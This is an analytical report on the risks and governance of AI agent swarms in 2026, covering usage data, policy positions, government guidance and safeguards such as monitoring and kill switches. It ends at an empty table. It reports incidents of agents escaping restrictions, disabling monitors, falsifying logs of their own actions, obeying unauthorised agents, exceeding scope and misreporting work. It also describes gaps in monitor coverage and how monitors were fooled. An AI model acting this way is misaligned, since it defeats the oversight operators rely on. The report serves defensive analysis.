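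*Agents of Chaos* tested six OpenClaw agents with unrestricted command-line access, but it can't show how many owners grant that access. Anthropic can measure automatic approval in Claude Code because every session passes through its product. But OpenClaw owners don't report their settings, and a model's provider sees only part of what the assistant does.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, made some agent activity public. Its posts are poor evidence of what agents do when people leave them alone, because a post looks the same whether an agent wrote it on its own initiative or because its owner told it to. The number of accounts is also poor evidence, since one person can register many agents. To measure how much of the activity people directed, researchers would need the owners' instructions as well as the posts.

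### What usage data miss

The published figures leave out much of the work that matters most for swarms. Anthropic's June study covers only interactive sessions, not automated use, which the company calls a substantial share of activity. The February study includes some automated use through the public API, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link those requests into sessions, so it couldn't tell whether 200 tool calls came from one agent or from 200 agents working together. We can't tell from either study how many swarms exist or how large they are.

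Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 136.1 million contributions on public GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, to coding agents, and 77% of those to Claude Code. The count uses different units for different products and omits private code and agents that leave no signature. If Claude Code's true share is close to 77%, a single fault in it could affect much of the world's agent-written code at once.

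Logs also record what agents did, not what happened as a result. A tool call that changes a supplier's address is logged as a successful edit whether or not the address is right, and the entry stays the same even if someone discovers a mistake months later. The 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible can't serve as an estimate of harm, because a reversible mistake also does lasting damage if nobody notices it in time.

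## Surveys, positions and official guidance: who asks for which limits

Anthropic's logs cover only its own customers, so measuring how common agents are across the economy requires a survey. The consulting firm McKinsey ran one online from 4 May to 8 June 2026. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 1,719 people in 97 countries responded and that McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world output. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents at firms with revenue of $1 billion or more said their firm was at least scaling agents, a stage beyond experiments and pilots. A year earlier, 27% said so.

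### Why adoption is not evidence of safety

The increase is probably real. McKinsey had 595 respondents at large firms, so sampling error alone would be about four percentage points either way. The level is less certain, because people at firms busy with AI have more reason to answer a survey about it. A firm also seems to count as scaling agents if it does so in a single department. IDM reports that only 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, the most common place for them, and 3% in manufacturing.

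These figures count firms that use agents. They don't show how many agents run at once, what the agents are allowed to do or whether anything has gone wrong. Firms adopt a tool because they expect to gain from it, or because they fear their competitors will, and they usually have to decide before they know much about rare accidents.

Even a good experience with agents would prove little about the risk of serious accidents. Forty per cent of 595 is about 240 respondents. If each of their firms had a one in 500 chance of a serious accident with agents in a year, there would be about a 62% chance that none of them had one, and every respondent could honestly report a good year. But if 10,000 firms used agents in the same way, about 20 would have a serious accident every year.

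Firms may also never notice harm to others. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half the incidents reached an outside party, and none of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent at the time. A survey of the firms that run agents would miss all those victims.

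Asking people how much they trust agents wouldn't settle the matter either, because most of the paid testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment presumably trusted the agent.

### Stopping development, full autonomy or large swarms

David Krueger, whose nonprofit Evitable campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, takes the strictest position. He told CBS News that a swarm is like a colony of bees, which all work for the hive and may be better viewed as one mind. If he is right, limits on each agent may do little to control the group. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND gives another reason to stop, though he doesn't call for a moratorium in the interview. He says swarms' capabilities are "already out ahead of our ability to monitor, supervise and evaluate" them.

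OpenAI had switched off the usual protections, so the July attack supports keeping them on at least as strongly as it supports a moratorium on development. A moratorium would also leave existing models in use, and a company can already run thousands of copies of them.

Mitchell and colleagues would rule out only fully autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, but accept that the balance of risk and benefit depends on the task and on what the human actually does.

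Mitchell and colleagues propose a narrower ban than their title suggests, because they define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. Codex in its usual preset would not qualify, because it writes code inside a sandbox. Removing both the sandbox and the approval requests would probably make it qualify, and OpenAI already advises against that combination. Under this definition, the ban is close to a demand for enforced limits, which much of the industry could accept.

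Their general claim about risk is more doubtful. It is plausible if an agent's authority stays the same while its autonomy grows. But an agent that scans legislation all day without approval is safer than one that makes payments with a tired clerk's approval. The argument also doesn't account for the number of agents, so it would permit 200 semi-autonomous agents that share a blind spot.

Davenport proposes making large swarms illegal because people can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents. The best argument for such a law is that an inspector can count agents far more easily than judge whether a company's monitoring works. The law also wouldn't depend on the agents behaving well, or on the developer being honest about their behaviour.

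However, agents are hard to count. If forty employees each have an assistant that edits the same database, the company has an unplanned swarm of forty, and lawmakers would have to ban it or explain why it doesn't count. A company could also run fewer but busier agents, which wouldn't help its reviewers. The law would also have banned the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, though their failed attempts at a proof harmed nobody.

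Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, gives another reason to doubt that numbers are what matters. He argues that the agents in the July attack behaved as a tribe, not a swarm. In his terms, members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as ants and flocking birds do. Members of a tribe also share norms, make sacrifices for the group and maintain institutions that outlast any one member. He cites the agents' vetoes, sacrifices and signed messages as evidence.

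If Morris is right, limits on lasting memory may matter more than a cap on the number of agents, since a tribe depends on what it hands down. But he goes too far when he writes that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community. Their logs contain words such as "collective", but we would expect models trained on human writing to use such words whether or not they had that awareness. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, explains the same behaviour without appealing to loyalty or a fear of death. An agent that expects to fail its task loses little by helping the others, so an ordinary calculation can lead it to make a sacrifice.

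### Wide use inside enforced limits

Most companies that sell agents take a middle position and would let agents do a great deal as long as software sets the boundaries. Outside those companies, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, supports something similar. He describes himself as an AI optimist and told CBS News that television and the internet also brought significant danger. He proposes examining who has access to AI and what they do with it, and then setting rules.

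This position has the best experimental support, because software reliably blocks actions an agent has no permission to take. It also keeps most of the benefits. The main objection is that people have to set the limits correctly, and they had failed to do so in most of the reported cases in which agents left a test environment. An agent that works for days on a hard task will also find mistakes in those limits that a hurried employee would miss.

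The War on the Rocks commentary raises a different objection, about who sets the limits. It calls the industry's promises to slow down "performative restraint", because the same companies build the models, hold the incident data and judge whether their own precautions are enough. OpenAI, for example, supplied the data for the outside investigation of the July attack and agreed its scope. The commentary grants some value to voluntary disclosure, which produced most of what the public knows about the attack. But it points out that disclosure afterwards can't show whether the development should have gone ahead, and it calls on defence ministries to act before swarms enter military chains of command.

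### Communication between agents

OpenAI's conduct implies that it doesn't see communication between agents as the problem. It trains models to share work through an official tool, and it lists unauthorised communication, not communication in general, among the causes of the July attack. Sam Altman, its chief executive, predicted in February 2026 that the future would be extremely multi-agent. The Navier–Stokes proof is the best argument for this view, since the agents exchanged millions of messages while working on it.

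A company can log, slow down or close an official channel, and agents that have one may be less likely to improvise another. But OpenAI also says that one cause was agents adopting goals from one another, and those goals can spread just as well through an official channel. The agent that posted "GO" before the attack would have been no less persuasive on an approved message board. OpenAI's view is reasonable only if an automated system checks what agents ask each other to do, because there are too many messages for a person to check.

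### The case for broad freedom

Few people argue in public that agents should have no enforced limits. The closest argument is about speed. Van Roo (2025), in *Swarms are For Agents, Not Just Drones*, begins with a night in September 2025 when Russia launched about 800 drones and missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine intercepted most of them, but enough got through. He concludes that wars now depend on "overwhelming the decision loop", and, as his title suggests, he sees a role for software agents as well as drones. He doesn't claim that such agents need no limits, but a defender whose agents wait for approval may lose to an opponent whose agents act within seconds.

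The War on the Rocks commentary starts from the same observation about speed but reaches the opposite conclusion, because agents that outpace an enemy also outpace the officers responsible for them. The two differ on whether a late action or a wrong one does more harm, and the answer is different for an air defence battery than for an accounts department.

As a rough example, suppose a clerk's approval of an invoice agent's payment costs two euros in time and delay, and a wrong payment costs 5,000 euros. If the clerk catches every mistake, approval is worth its cost when more than one payment in 2,500 would be wrong. If the clerk catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the share that Anthropic's testers refused, approval is worth its cost only when more than about one payment in 340 would be wrong. Poor human review is therefore one of the better arguments for giving agents more freedom.

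However, the calculation assumes that the worst mistake costs 5,000 euros and that mistakes come one at a time. Neither assumption holds for a swarm that can empty the company's account in an afternoon. The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone except the company. An owner who runs an OpenClaw assistant with unrestricted access can fairly claim the right to risk his own files, but not to put at risk the people whose websites and inboxes the assistant can reach. The case for broad freedom is therefore strongest where the company can undo mistakes, bears the losses itself and has a separate limit on the total loss.

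### The model that OpenAI held back

Developers also limit agents by deciding which models to release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after its own safety tests, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission and tried to use outside tools when doing so would be unsafe. It also failed to report accurately what it had and had not done, and it did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

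Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and honest reporting. Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks was also one of the causes of the July attack, so the trait that makes an agent useful over long tasks may also lead it out of scope.

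The decision is credible evidence that the problem was serious, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to go ahead. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI applies a consistent standard. Press accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, which went out of scope in AISI's simulations too, though its cyber filters were off in those tests.

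Mint's headline calls the decision a pause, while Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* calls it an abandonment and reports that OpenAI confirmed it without giving a new date. OpenAI planned to focus on making later models safer. The honesty failures are especially relevant to customers who build swarms, because an orchestrator usually has no information about its subagents' actions except their reports. If those reports are wrong, the orchestrator will plan the next step on false information.

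OpenAI had also halted training, testing and tool use with its most capable models that month until it had added precautions. It did so after an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. The agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. In that time, 200 agents that each take 30 actions an hour would take 15,000 actions.

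### What governments ask of companies that use agents

IMDA, the Singaporean regulator, published its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises companies to assess and limit risks before deploying an agent, keep people accountable for what the agent does, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain answerable under ordinary law for harm their agents cause.

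The joint guide by Australia and its Five Eyes partners followed at the end of April. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) summarises its central advice as deploying agents step by step while reassessing them against new threats. The agencies also ask for monitoring, clear accountability and human oversight. Step-by-step deployment suits a swarm well, provided the company increases the number of agents and their authority at different times. If it increases both at once and something goes wrong, it won't know which change was responsible.

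On 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test agents. The guide uses the term "super intelligence" because a presidential order now requires agencies to use it for AI in general, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Five Eyes guide, which the NSA co-wrote, came out more than five months earlier, though National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October guide the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents.

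NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's task limits or means of oversight. They advise companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and to route network access through a monitored gateway that reaches only listed addresses. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend starting or resuming a run only when senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. They also advise companies to check after an incident that their improved controls would have caught it, for example by replaying what the agents did.

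That advice fits the July attack closely. OpenAI might have learned from a replay that its rebuilt package store still left the agents free to find another channel. Senior leaders would also have decided whether to restart, and they might have asked why agents had administrator rights.

The word "uninstructed" excludes any action that an attacker caused, for example with a hidden instruction in an email. The Mitiga co-founder considers this a serious gap. He also objects that the guide's monitoring advice doesn't cover the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. He sells security services, but his second point is good, because an agent can't rewrite a log that the receiving system keeps. He also wants companies to keep such logs for longer. It took 72 days for anyone to notice that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Google took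 about four months to confirm a breach by its model Gemini.

His first objection is less convincing. A hijacked agent is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which companies already have guidance. The definition is harder to apply inside a swarm. Suppose an attacker hijacks one agent, which persuades fifty others to leak data. The fifty were indirectly following an adversary's instruction, so their actions may not count as a control incident. If the first agent had done the same thing without being hijacked, they probably would count. The company would have to stop all fifty-one agents either way, and it might not know for weeks whether the first had been hijacked.

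NIST addresses the guide mainly to developers and testers and says only that it may also apply to companies that deploy agents. Those companies may get more guidance later. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans separate guidance on incidents with autonomous agents, after a workshop with over 400 participants, some of whom warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

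### Europe's binding rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is law unlike these guides, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. The oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

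These duties are binding but don't yet apply, because the EU has postponed them. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

It would also not apply to many swarms. Paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the manufacturer could probably run the free version of its 200 agents without breaching Article 14. A firm that used the same agents to rank job applicants would have to comply. But the article doesn't specify how many systems one person may oversee. One employee with a stop button for 200 agents might satisfy it on paper, and regulators and courts would have to decide whether that oversight is effective.

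### The UN panel's warning

On 21 September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on the July attack. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, names three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He believes all three came together in July.

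The statement's most quoted line is that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The evidence for this is mixed. The panel describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default explanation. If that explanation is right, the incident doesn't show that the neglected safeguards would have failed if applied. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once. This supports the panel's call to combine several layers of safeguards, but it also shows that layers can share a weakness, in this case a company that didn't recognise what its staff had seen.

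The panel is more concerned about what happens as models improve. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but if it pursues the wrong goal, it is also more likely to succeed. A safeguard that works today might therefore fail against an agent that understands it and can plan around it. This is a good reason to keep retesting limits, although one incident can't show how soon such a failure will happen. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

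The panel makes no recommendations either, but some governments have gone slightly further. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, 22 countries declared on the same day that AI must remain under human direction, insight and control, and indicated that an independent supervisory body is needed, though the declaration doesn't create one.

### Which texts cover groups

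| Text | Binding? | What it offers on groups of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | No | Its three main risk factors (scope, reversibility and autonomy) describe one agent |
| Five Eyes guide | No | Notes that agents can create subagents |
| UN panel's brief | No | Examines agents that communicated across runs meant to be separate |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guide | No | Covers incidents with "one or more" agents; advises companies to pause similar agents and remove hidden channels |
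| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No specific rule |

The American guide is the most useful of the five for a swarm. It advises companies to investigate similar agents after an incident, which makes sense when two hundred copies share a model. It also advises having models from a different family, as well as people, cross-check the facts. Using a different family could reduce the bias that Wijk and colleagues saw in their analysis agents, which shared a model with some of the attackers.

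Voluntary advice can still have legal effects. Lawyers who advise on such matters predict in the National Law Review that the American practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Courts can also hear cases about agents without a law specific to them. California is suing OpenAI under the state's existing rules on unfair competition and public nuisance. If the manufacturer's agents paid a fraudster, a court could ask why one agent was able to both change a supplier's bank details and release the payment, even if Article 14 had not yet taken effect.

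## Safeguards: how much freedom is justified now and what would justify more

The manufacturer would have a better answer for that court if its payment software had refused to let one agent do both. Such a rule takes little effort to add and works whatever the agents decide. Most safeguards are less complete, and each justifies more freedom in some ways than in others. A fast way to stop a swarm, for example, helps justify letting it run for longer but does little to justify letting it make payments, because the money can leave the account before anyone notices a mistake.

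### Permissions that end with the task

An agent that does many jobs tends to collect the permissions for all of them. Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions, announced in October 2026, would give an agent only the authority an approved task needs, and only while the task lasts. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026), the permissions can shrink or expire as the task changes, and company-wide policies keep an agent from getting authority its user lacks. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* describes an agent that analyses accounting documents, much like the invoice agents. It starts with no standing permissions and doesn't inherit all of its user's permissions.

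This could justify giving a swarm more tools. The same agents could work on purchasing, accounts and stock records, because no agent would hold credentials for all three at once. It would also make long runs less dangerous, since a leaked credential might no longer work the next day. The measured evidence for enforced permissions comes from other systems, such as the PyBot server that rejected a request for administrator access.

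People can still grant too much, as the engineer's role in Amazon's Kiro case showed. Microsoft guards against some of these mistakes by blocking certain sweeping privileges for agents. Even an administrator can't consent to give an agent full control of all user accounts.

The biggest gap is that an agent can misuse permissions it needs, for example after it reads a malicious instruction in a supplier's document. To address this, Microsoft is adding a system that keeps reassessing each agent's risk and checks whether the agent's actions still match what the user wanted. That check is a monitor and can miss things, as MAS-Guard did. Narrow permissions also don't stop two agents from combining theirs.

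### Identities and traceable orders

Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and an explicit purpose. Records should let a company quickly answer "what happened, under what authority, and what changed?" Time limits should usually apply to permissions and access tokens, so that an agent can keep the same identity across tasks and build up a record. Companies also have to find unregistered agents, and Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's tools can now discover 60 types of agents that run on employees' own machines.

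An identity shows who sent a message but not whether the sender had the right to give an order. Before the July attack, an agent went ahead because another agent had posted "GO", although neither had the authority to approve anything. Traceable delegation would address this by linking every order to the person whose request it serves, and the tool that carries out the action would check that link. If a subagent asks the payment software to release 900 euros, the software looks for a clerk's approval of that payment and refuses if it finds none, whatever the orchestrator said.

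Verified identity is the safeguard that could best justify letting agents start other agents. Each new agent would get no more authority than its parent, and the company could find and stop an agent and all its descendants at once. The evidence comes mostly from cases in which identity was missing or weak, such as the self-chosen names on the German wiki and the unchecked signature in the July attack.

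Traceable orders don't help much against a hijacked agent, which keeps its valid identity and its link to a real person. The company's records also need protection from the agents they describe, because in July some agents wrote false entries about their own actions. OpenAI now recommends storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

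### Monitoring and its coverage

In OpenAI's newer monitoring, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. That is a small burden compared with the 50 reviewers whom 200 busy agents would need. Automated monitoring is therefore the main argument for allowing swarms that people can't follow, and for letting their agents exchange free text.

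The argument depends on how much of the swarm the monitor covers. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test this. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that the monitor covered only about 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a more capable model. In a swarm of 200 equally active agents, the unmonitored share would equal the work of 12 to 50 agents. The researchers also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. Such gaps are worse than random ones because an agent trying to hide its actions could look for them.

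The estimate describes the system as it was on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Their 61-page report remains internal, and OpenAI had the right to redact the public summary. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claimed that monitoring covers all internal deployments that use tools. A second audit would be the natural way to confirm this.

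METR and Redwood advised OpenAI to check agents every few minutes or messages (not only when a task ends), to confirm that the monitoring takes place, and to retest it regularly. Frequent checks matter most for a swarm, because a monitor that reads only finished runs can't stop a run that is going wrong.

Coverage also doesn't measure how hard a monitor is to fool. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring of agents. METR (2026) reported new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. In June, METR (2026) added that the researcher, playing an AI model, had disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, though METR judged that current models would find this very hard. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

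That reassurance holds only while a model's reasoning is readable and reveals its plans. It may also be out of date, because OpenAI has reportedly since confirmed that agents running GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra disabled the company's monitoring system.

There is some evidence that monitors catch real misbehaviour. In July, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, adding a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. But the company knew these cases in advance. Planting new bad actions is a better test, and Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. At that rate, about 11 of every 100 such actions a swarm attempts would get through.

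### Stopping a group in time

A monitor is useful only if someone or something acts on its alerts. OpenAI introduced Control Room in November to make stopping jobs quick and certain. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, Control Room denies the request, and the agents in that job can't choose another action. This works even if the agents resist or the researcher's own code is faulty.

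Stopping the agents takes up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores each authorisation to cope with the number of requests. In that time, 200 agents that each take 30 actions an hour would take about 58 actions in total. The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do.

OpenAI's August rules set targets for those steps. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps took the full time, the same 200 agents would take about 6,000 actions before they stopped. The pause rule is still a good one because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

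The September incident showed why the default matters. A human reviewer acknowledged the monitor's alert, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped. According to The Insider, the monitor itself can now send the stop order to Control Room. If the alert came after 15 minutes, as in September, 200 agents would take about 1,560 actions before stopping, instead of about 16,500.

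A reliable way to stop agents supports longer runs and larger groups where harm builds up over hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took most of a day to get from one server to administrator control of several groups of servers, so stopping them in the first hour would probably have prevented the worst of the harm. A reliable stop supports much less freedom to send emails or make payments, because a single action can do all the damage.

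Control Room also does not undo what the agents have already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process itself may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program an agent started could therefore continue, and notes the agent left could mislead later agents, as happened in July. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on false alarms or how often it has stopped a job.

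The system covers OpenAI's research but not its customers' swarms. The manufacturer could apply the same principle by putting its shutdown control at a point every agent has to pass through. If the accounting system withdraws all 200 agents' credentials at once, the manufacturer can cut them off from it without knowing which are still running. OpenAI's system also denies all requests if Control Room breaks down. The manufacturer could adopt the same rule because invoices can wait for an hour, though a hospital might not be able to.

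### Training agents to give up and to doubt one another

Two causes of the July attack, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and deference to other agents, are partly matters of training. OpenAI wrote in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that it had trained GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or unclear. Newer OpenAI models still kept going in July, so either this training did not carry over or later training for persistence outweighed it.

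The same work contains the best measurements of what such training can do. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, taught two older models to reason about written rules against covert actions. A covert action is one that withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. That is a large improvement for one assistant, but if 200 agents each faced one such situation and acted independently, a 0.4% rate would still mean about a 55% chance of at least one covert action.

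Some of the improvement may also have come from the models behaving better when they suspected a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that such suspicions often appeared in the models' reasoning, and that covert actions increased when researchers removed them.

Training can also help agents work for longer. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that a model it trained to remember them stayed within its limits for longer.

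None of these results measures whether agents obey other agents that lack authority. A developer could test this by planting orders from such agents and counting how many recipients comply. Training agents to be more sceptical of these orders could help a lot. In the earlier example with 20 recipients per agent, halving the acceptance rate from 8% to 4% was enough to keep a bad instruction from spreading widely. Still, the payment software's refusal is more dependable than an agent's scepticism, so this training works best as a second layer of protection.

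A company can address impossible tasks without retraining by giving agents a way to report "cannot complete", counting that as a valid result and having a person read the reports. The manufacturer could include invoices without delivery records in its tests and check how many agents report the gap and how many guess. It should also include difficult invoices that agents can solve, because agents that give up too easily aren't much use either. OpenAI and Apollo likewise trained their models on examples that discouraged needless refusals.

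### Outside assessment and safety cases

Companies that buy agents can't inspect a developer's training or monitors, so they depend on the developer's word unless outsiders check it. In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will work with its internal models and data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

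- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and will also assess monitoring.
- Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

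The terms give the assessors some independence. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

In September, Sam Altman agreed to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. The blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall well short of that promise. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain staff, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The last omission is serious because staff saw warning signs before the July attack and let the agents continue, which no test of a model would reveal. Limited assessments can still be worth having, since short visits with restricted access produced the estimate of monitoring coverage.

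Outside assessment makes a developer's figures more credible, which would allow customers to rely more on the developer's monitors. It doesn't make any agent safer by itself, and the manufacturer can't learn from it whether its own 200 agents are safe with its suppliers.

For that, the manufacturer would need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such documents an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Raj reports that OpenAI nevertheless requires an approved safety case for every research job with agents, so the approved ones presumably fall short of the ideal. OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model by employees or customers.

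The manufacturer's version could be a few pages long. It would state what the agents may do, the largest loss the company accepts, the tests behind that figure, and who is responsible. It would also list the assumptions, such as the model version and the number of agents. Dykstra adds that such a document should state what remains unknown.

The best evidence in a safety case comes from attempts to prove it wrong. Before OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used compression tool. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training without internet access. The result supports this kind of testing, but it also means the environment had contained serious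 undetected flaws.

### What a clean record proves

A company can also cite its agents' record. If a group of agents completes n independent runs without a failure, and n is large, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit is the failure rate p at which n clean runs in a row would have a 5% chance of happening, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. To claim a rate under 0.1%, the company therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs.

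Runs in a swarm are rarely independent, however. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in a batch and ρ is the correlation between them. With batches of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 3,000 clean runs count as only about 275 independent runs. The upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.1%.

To get back to 0.1%, the company would need about 32,700 clean runs in 327 batches. Larger batches would hardly help, because at this correlation a batch can't count for more than ten independent runs, however many agents it contains. A company that wants evidence quickly should therefore vary the conditions and run many small batches.

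The correction is rough and still assumes that the batches are independent. Copies of one model may all fail on an invoice format that has never come up, and no number of ordinary runs would reveal the problem, so testers have to plant unusual cases.

The strength of a record also depends on how many failures the checks detect, so runs that no monitor covers add no evidence. If the checks detect half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. If they detect only 13.6%, the share of Anthropic's planted commands that testers caught, 3,000 independent runs without a detected failure support a bound of about 0.7%.

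Even a failure rate under 0.1% may be too high, depending on how much harm each failure does. The 200 agents process 9,600 invoices a day, so that rate would allow up to nine or ten failures daily.

When the system changes, part of its track record has to be built again. A newer model can be worse. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's safety chief admitted that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at being honest and staying within its scope. An update to the same model can also undo earlier progress. In the work by OpenAI and Apollo, further training for performance alone eroded the safety training, and deceptive actions increased again.

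A new tool lets agents make mistakes that could not have appeared in their past record. For example, a record from agents that had no access to email doesn't show whether they would use it safely. In a larger group, each agent may send messages to more agents, so a bad instruction that would have stopped spreading in a smaller group could continue to spread.

When the model changes, the count restarts only in part, because some evidence still applies. A payment limit that the bank enforces works with any model, but evidence about the old model's judgement does not transfer to the new one. Dykstra recommends recording the assumptions behind each piece of evidence so people can see which evidence a change invalidates.

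### Which freedoms the evidence supports

The table is based on judgement, not measurement. It covers capable agents at the end of 2026 and assumes that the company running them can log their actions and stop the whole group.

| Dimension | Supported now | Supported under conditions | Not yet supported | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
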